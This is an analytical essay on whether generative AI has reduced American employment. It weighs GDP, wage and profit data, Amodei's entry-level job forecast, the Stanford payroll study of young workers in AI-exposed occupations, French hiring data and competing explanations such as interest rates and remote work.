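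A single year of growth above Gordon's ceiling would not mean much by itself, because the ceiling describes growth sustained over long periods. America has exceeded it in individual boom years, such as 1984. The source of the growth matters too, since building data centres and filling warehouses can raise GDP before AI has made any office more productive. James Hamilton's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (Econbrowser, 2026), which discusses the first estimate for the third quarter, found that investment in AI was making a big contribution, though imported equipment reduced its net effect, and that the main change from the previous quarter was in firms' stocks of unsold goods.

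Real wages are clearly weak. Hourly pay adjusted for inflation fell over the year to September, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real average hourly earnings decreased 0.7 percent*, and did not recover the next month, according to its *Real average hourly earnings for all employees were unchanged in October*. Full-time workers did worse on another official measure. *Median Weekly Earnings Reach $1,232 in Third Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that their median pay rose 1.5% over the year while consumer prices rose 3.5%, a real cut of nearly 2%. Inflation may explain much of this, just as The Economist blamed expensive food for the hardship of Engels' pause. AI could also hold down pay if the workers it displaced competed for the remaining jobs, but then unemployment should probably have risen, and it fell.

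Companies are doing much better than their employees. Batten (2026), in *U.S. GDP Growth in Q2 Unrevised in Second Estimate; Corporate Profits Surged*, reported that profits rose by 9.1% in the second quarter and by 22.8% over four quarters. The Bureau of Economic Analysis recorded a further rise of $206bn in the third quarter. The magazine described this jump, but profits had last grown so fast in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The total also combines the profits of companies that use AI with those of companies that supply it. A chip designer can profit greatly from the AI boom before its customers know which jobs, if any, the chips can do.

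The Bureau of Labor Statistics found little or no change in employment in any major industry in November. Manufacturing had gained 117,000 jobs since its low point in December 2025. Financial activities, an industry with a lot of office work exposed to AI, had lost 129,000 jobs since its peak in May 2025. High interest rates, which discourage borrowing, could account for some of that decline, and job losses in one industry are not the broad loss that The Economist meant.

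Hamilton's recession index, which he calculates from GDP figures, was 3.5% in October, slightly better than in the previous two quarters. The October figure covers the second quarter, because he waits for another quarter's data before judging each one.

The lack of a recession weakens the argument from employment figures more than it supports it. The Economist noted that almost all of the routine jobs America has lost disappeared during downturns, when companies had to make radical changes to survive. Every figure it had used since 2023 to show that AI was not taking office workers' jobs came from a growing economy. Managers who have put off replacing staff with AI may go ahead once sales fall. The white-collar share of employment might be slow to reflect those losses, since a recession that also closed restaurants and building sites could push the share up, as the pandemic did in 2020.

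## Later studies of exposed occupations and young workers

National employment figures can miss harm to a small group, such as the entry-level workers whom Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to harm first. In May 2025, he warned in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10-20% in one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so the fastest version of the forecast has failed, but slower versions could still come true.

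Axios also reported that Amodei and others expected companies to stop opening new positions first, then stop replacing people who left, and only then replace existing staff with AI. Nobody would lose a job in the first two stages, so they would look much like an ordinary slump in hiring.

Amodei has since wavered. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, the other 10% would expand to fill people's time (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). A month later he said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

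### The mix of occupations

If AI were eliminating office jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in exposed occupations would shrink. The Budget Lab at Yale University and the Brookings Institution, a think-tank in Washington, looked for such a decline in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. According to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the shares of Americans in jobs with high, medium and low exposure hardly changed. Exposed occupations also did not account for a growing share of the unemployed.

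The researchers also compared how quickly the mix of occupations was changing with how quickly it changed after computers and the internet arrived. The change was slightly faster this time, but it had sped up before ChatGPT existed. The Budget Lab's later update, quoted by Fortune (2026), again found "stability, not major disruption at an economy-wide level".

This is a better test than The Economist's white-collar share because it sorts jobs by exposure and compares AI with earlier technologies. It supports the magazine's claim that AI would not quickly cause mass unemployment. It is weaker evidence about the long run, since computers also changed office work slowly at first and then kept changing it for decades. The method is also too coarse for small groups, and Brookings compares it to detecting a burning house but possibly missing "a small fire starting on the stove".

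### From 13% to 19%

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), three economists at Stanford University, used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. They followed a fixed set of employers from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5m and 5m full-time workers in any month. They divided occupations into fifths using Eloundou's exposure scores, then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths with workers of the same age in the other three.

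Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. For every 100 employed in each group at the start, there were about 89 in the exposed group and 110 in the other at the end. The 19% therefore doesn't mean that employers cut 19% of their young staff, but that employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others.

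The Stanford team reported a 13% decline in its first version, in August 2025, and 16% in the version of November 2025. Those estimates came from a regression that compared workers within the same firm, so that job losses at a company shrinking for other reasons would not be attributed to AI. In August 2026 the economists switched their headline figure to the simple comparison. On that measure the gap widened by four percentage points, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, not by the six points that separate 19% from the first version's 13%.

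Although the headline number has grown, part of the stricter, within-firm evidence behind it has weakened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved their matching of job titles to occupations, then reran the regression on newer data with their August 2025 filters. The estimated decline for the most exposed fifth dropped from 11.7 log points, which are close to percentages, to 5.3, and was no longer statistically significant. With looser filters it was 6.8 and significant. The estimate for the next most exposed fifth held up, at 12.8.

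The same economists report no widespread displacement, and their data support this. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in exposed jobs rose by about 10%. Base pay also barely diverged, though the records exclude bonuses and shares.

How people use AI also seems to matter. The economists used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Employment of young workers declined in the first group. In the second, the older data showed no such decline and the newer data were mixed. The economists suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, more easily than knowledge gained through practice.

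### Dismissed or never hired

Suppose an insurer employs 100 junior analysts and 30 of them leave each year for promotions or other companies. If it hires only 19 replacements, it ends the year with 89 analysts without dismissing anyone.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern in payroll records. Hiring of young workers weakened more in exposed occupations than elsewhere. The rate at which young workers left their employers fell in both groups, and by at least as much in the most exposed jobs, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised it. They also note some contrary evidence from California, where other researchers found signs of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

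Tests that look for rising unemployment among people from exposed occupations, including Yale's, can miss graduates whom no company hires. These graduates do not appear in layoff figures or employers' records, and unlike most dismissed workers, they generally cannot claim unemployment insurance. If they take restaurant jobs or return to university, they do not count as unemployed. If they look for work, official surveys still classify unemployed people by their last job, and they may never have had one.

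### How a 19% gap gets lost in the national figures

People aged 22 to 25 make up slightly less than 10% of the Stanford payroll sample, and 57% of them worked in exposed occupations in November 2022. Rounding their share of the sample up to 10% and applying it to America's roughly 160m workers gives 16m young workers.

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
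| Exposed occupations | 9.1m | 8.1m | −1.0m |
| Less exposed occupations | 6.9m | 7.6m | +0.7m |
| All | 16.0m | 15.7m | −0.3m |

If exposed employment had also grown by 10%, it would have reached 10.0m, which is 1.9m more than the actual figure. If 1.9m extra people were all looking for work, the unemployment rate would be about 1.1 percentage points higher, a noticeable rise. But exposed occupations actually lost a million jobs, and growth in other occupations offset all but 0.3m of them. That remaining loss would add only about 0.2 points to the unemployment rate, even if all 0.3m people were looking for work. A rise of that size over three and a half years is easy to miss when the rate fell by half a point in the past year alone.

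These numbers are probably too high, because exposed jobs make up a larger share of the payroll sample than of the national economy. Losing half of the 9.1m exposed jobs would raise unemployment by less than three points, even if nobody found other work. For unemployment to reach the 10% in Amodei's forecast, about 10m more people would have to be unemployed. AI would therefore have to displace many older workers too, and there is little sign of that so far. Amodei's forecast also covers entry-level jobs, where the gap widened by about 0.36 points a month in the year to June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 36% in May 2030, but AI is improving quickly, so that projection may be unreliable.

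### France and Anthropic

In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported a similar pattern in *Generative AI*, a post for the Banque de France, the French central bank. They found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations that generative AI can most easily perform or assist. Fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop in hiring at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations.

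American companies have adjusted by hiring less, as French companies have, even though they can dismiss people easily. The American case is more telling because French employment law makes permanent staff expensive to dismiss, so French companies might be expected to hire less whatever the cause.

The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) offers a general slump as another explanation for weak youth hiring in America, where seasonal hiring of teenagers had slowed even in industries that AI hardly touches. A slump does not by itself explain why, in the Stanford data, young people's employment grew in less exposed jobs and shrank in exposed ones.

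The evidence most awkward for Amodei comes from his own company. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued that AI had not materially raised American unemployment. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory found unemployment had risen no more among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates than among people in less exposed jobs. No occupation in the government's database had all of its tasks handled by Claude. McCrory did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI". The 2023 article made no such dated forecast, although McCrory's qualification leaves room to argue about the cause of any rise.

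McCrory did accept that hiring had softened for young people in exposed jobs. In March, *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) had estimated a 14% relative decline in such hiring, which was barely statistically significant. Some of the young people who were not hired might have stayed in their existing jobs or chosen other careers. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), a summary of McCrory's essay, adds that AI's effect on this hiring is hard to separate from the effects of tighter monetary policy, remote work and the slowdown after the pandemic.

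### The dispute over the cause

Employment in exposed occupations had begun to fall relative to other occupations before ChatGPT. It had risen during the pandemic, when office workers could work from home and waiters could not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this. They found that young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018-19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The fall had reversed the pandemic rise by November 2022, and then continued for about another 17 points. If the pandemic were the whole explanation, the fall should have stopped once it had reversed the rise.

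Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, so they are an obvious alternative explanation for the decline. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. When the economists controlled for this sensitivity, the estimated decline for the most exposed young workers changed only from 17.9 points to 17.8. The control is imperfect because it relies on how employment responded to rates before 2020, mainly in goods-producing industries. The timing is stronger evidence against this explanation, since the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

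Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped, and a tax change in 2022 made software development more expensive for them. These changes probably explain some of the trouble for young programmers, but they cannot explain the wider pattern, which remained when the economists left out computer occupations and, separately, technology firms.

Researchers disagree about the role of remote work. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that AI exposure mattered much less once they accounted for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on payroll records and got the opposite result. Jobs exposed to AI are often also jobs that can be done from home, which makes the two effects hard to separate, so the answer may depend heavily on the data.

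The Stanford result weakens most after controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation, which halves the estimated decline from 18 points to 9 and leaves it only weakly significant. If recent graduates are struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is the better one. But if AI is good at what universities teach, the control removes part of AI's effect. Young people's employment also fell in exposed jobs that few graduates do, which suggests that problems specific to graduates don't explain the whole decline.

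The timing of the decline also bears on whether AI caused it. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau study, found that hiring of young workers in exposed industries fell almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, though some shifts dated from the start of the pandemic. Such an early fall is hard to attribute to AI, because hardly any firms were using it then, unless they paused hiring in anticipation, as IBM said it expected to. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded that, with their strictest controls, the decline became significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably explained some of the earlier fall. This makes the AI explanation more plausible, because the later date better fits the spread of the technology.

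It is also unclear whether the gap is nearly this large nationally. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was 2.2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of the discrepancy. The two sources show similar gaps in professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing much better than their peers.

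AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some private offices, given how long the gap has been growing and where it is concentrated. How much of the 19% is due to AI is unknown, and *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) does not present the figure as an estimate of AI's effect.

### Incumbents and newcomers

In 2023 The Economist predicted modest effects on employment as a whole, and the findings on total employment, the mix of occupations and experienced workers support that prediction. The contrast between industries also supports its argument, though tentatively. The Economist had expected regulation and public ownership to protect exposed workers, and in the government survey young people in exposed jobs did best in education, health care and public administration. The large gap is in professional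 services and finance, where private firms have more freedom to cut costs.

The Stanford and French results count against the magazine's timetable. The Economist based it on an occupation that survived for decades after its replacement arrived. If AI caused even the smaller decline, of 9 points, it affected a whole age group's prospects in exposed work within four years. The results also make the magazine's May 2025 claim that there was "no evidence of an AI hit" look too broad.

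The 2023 article did not discuss who gets a first job. Its title addressed people who already had jobs, and they have been fairly safe. When AT&T automated its telephone exchanges, the women working at the switchboards suffered, while the next generation found other work. Since generative AI arrived, people already working in exposed occupations have mostly kept their jobs, while newcomers have had to look elsewhere. Growth in less exposed occupations suggests that many newcomers have found work, but these studies do not establish whether those jobs will lead to careers as good as the ones they replaced.
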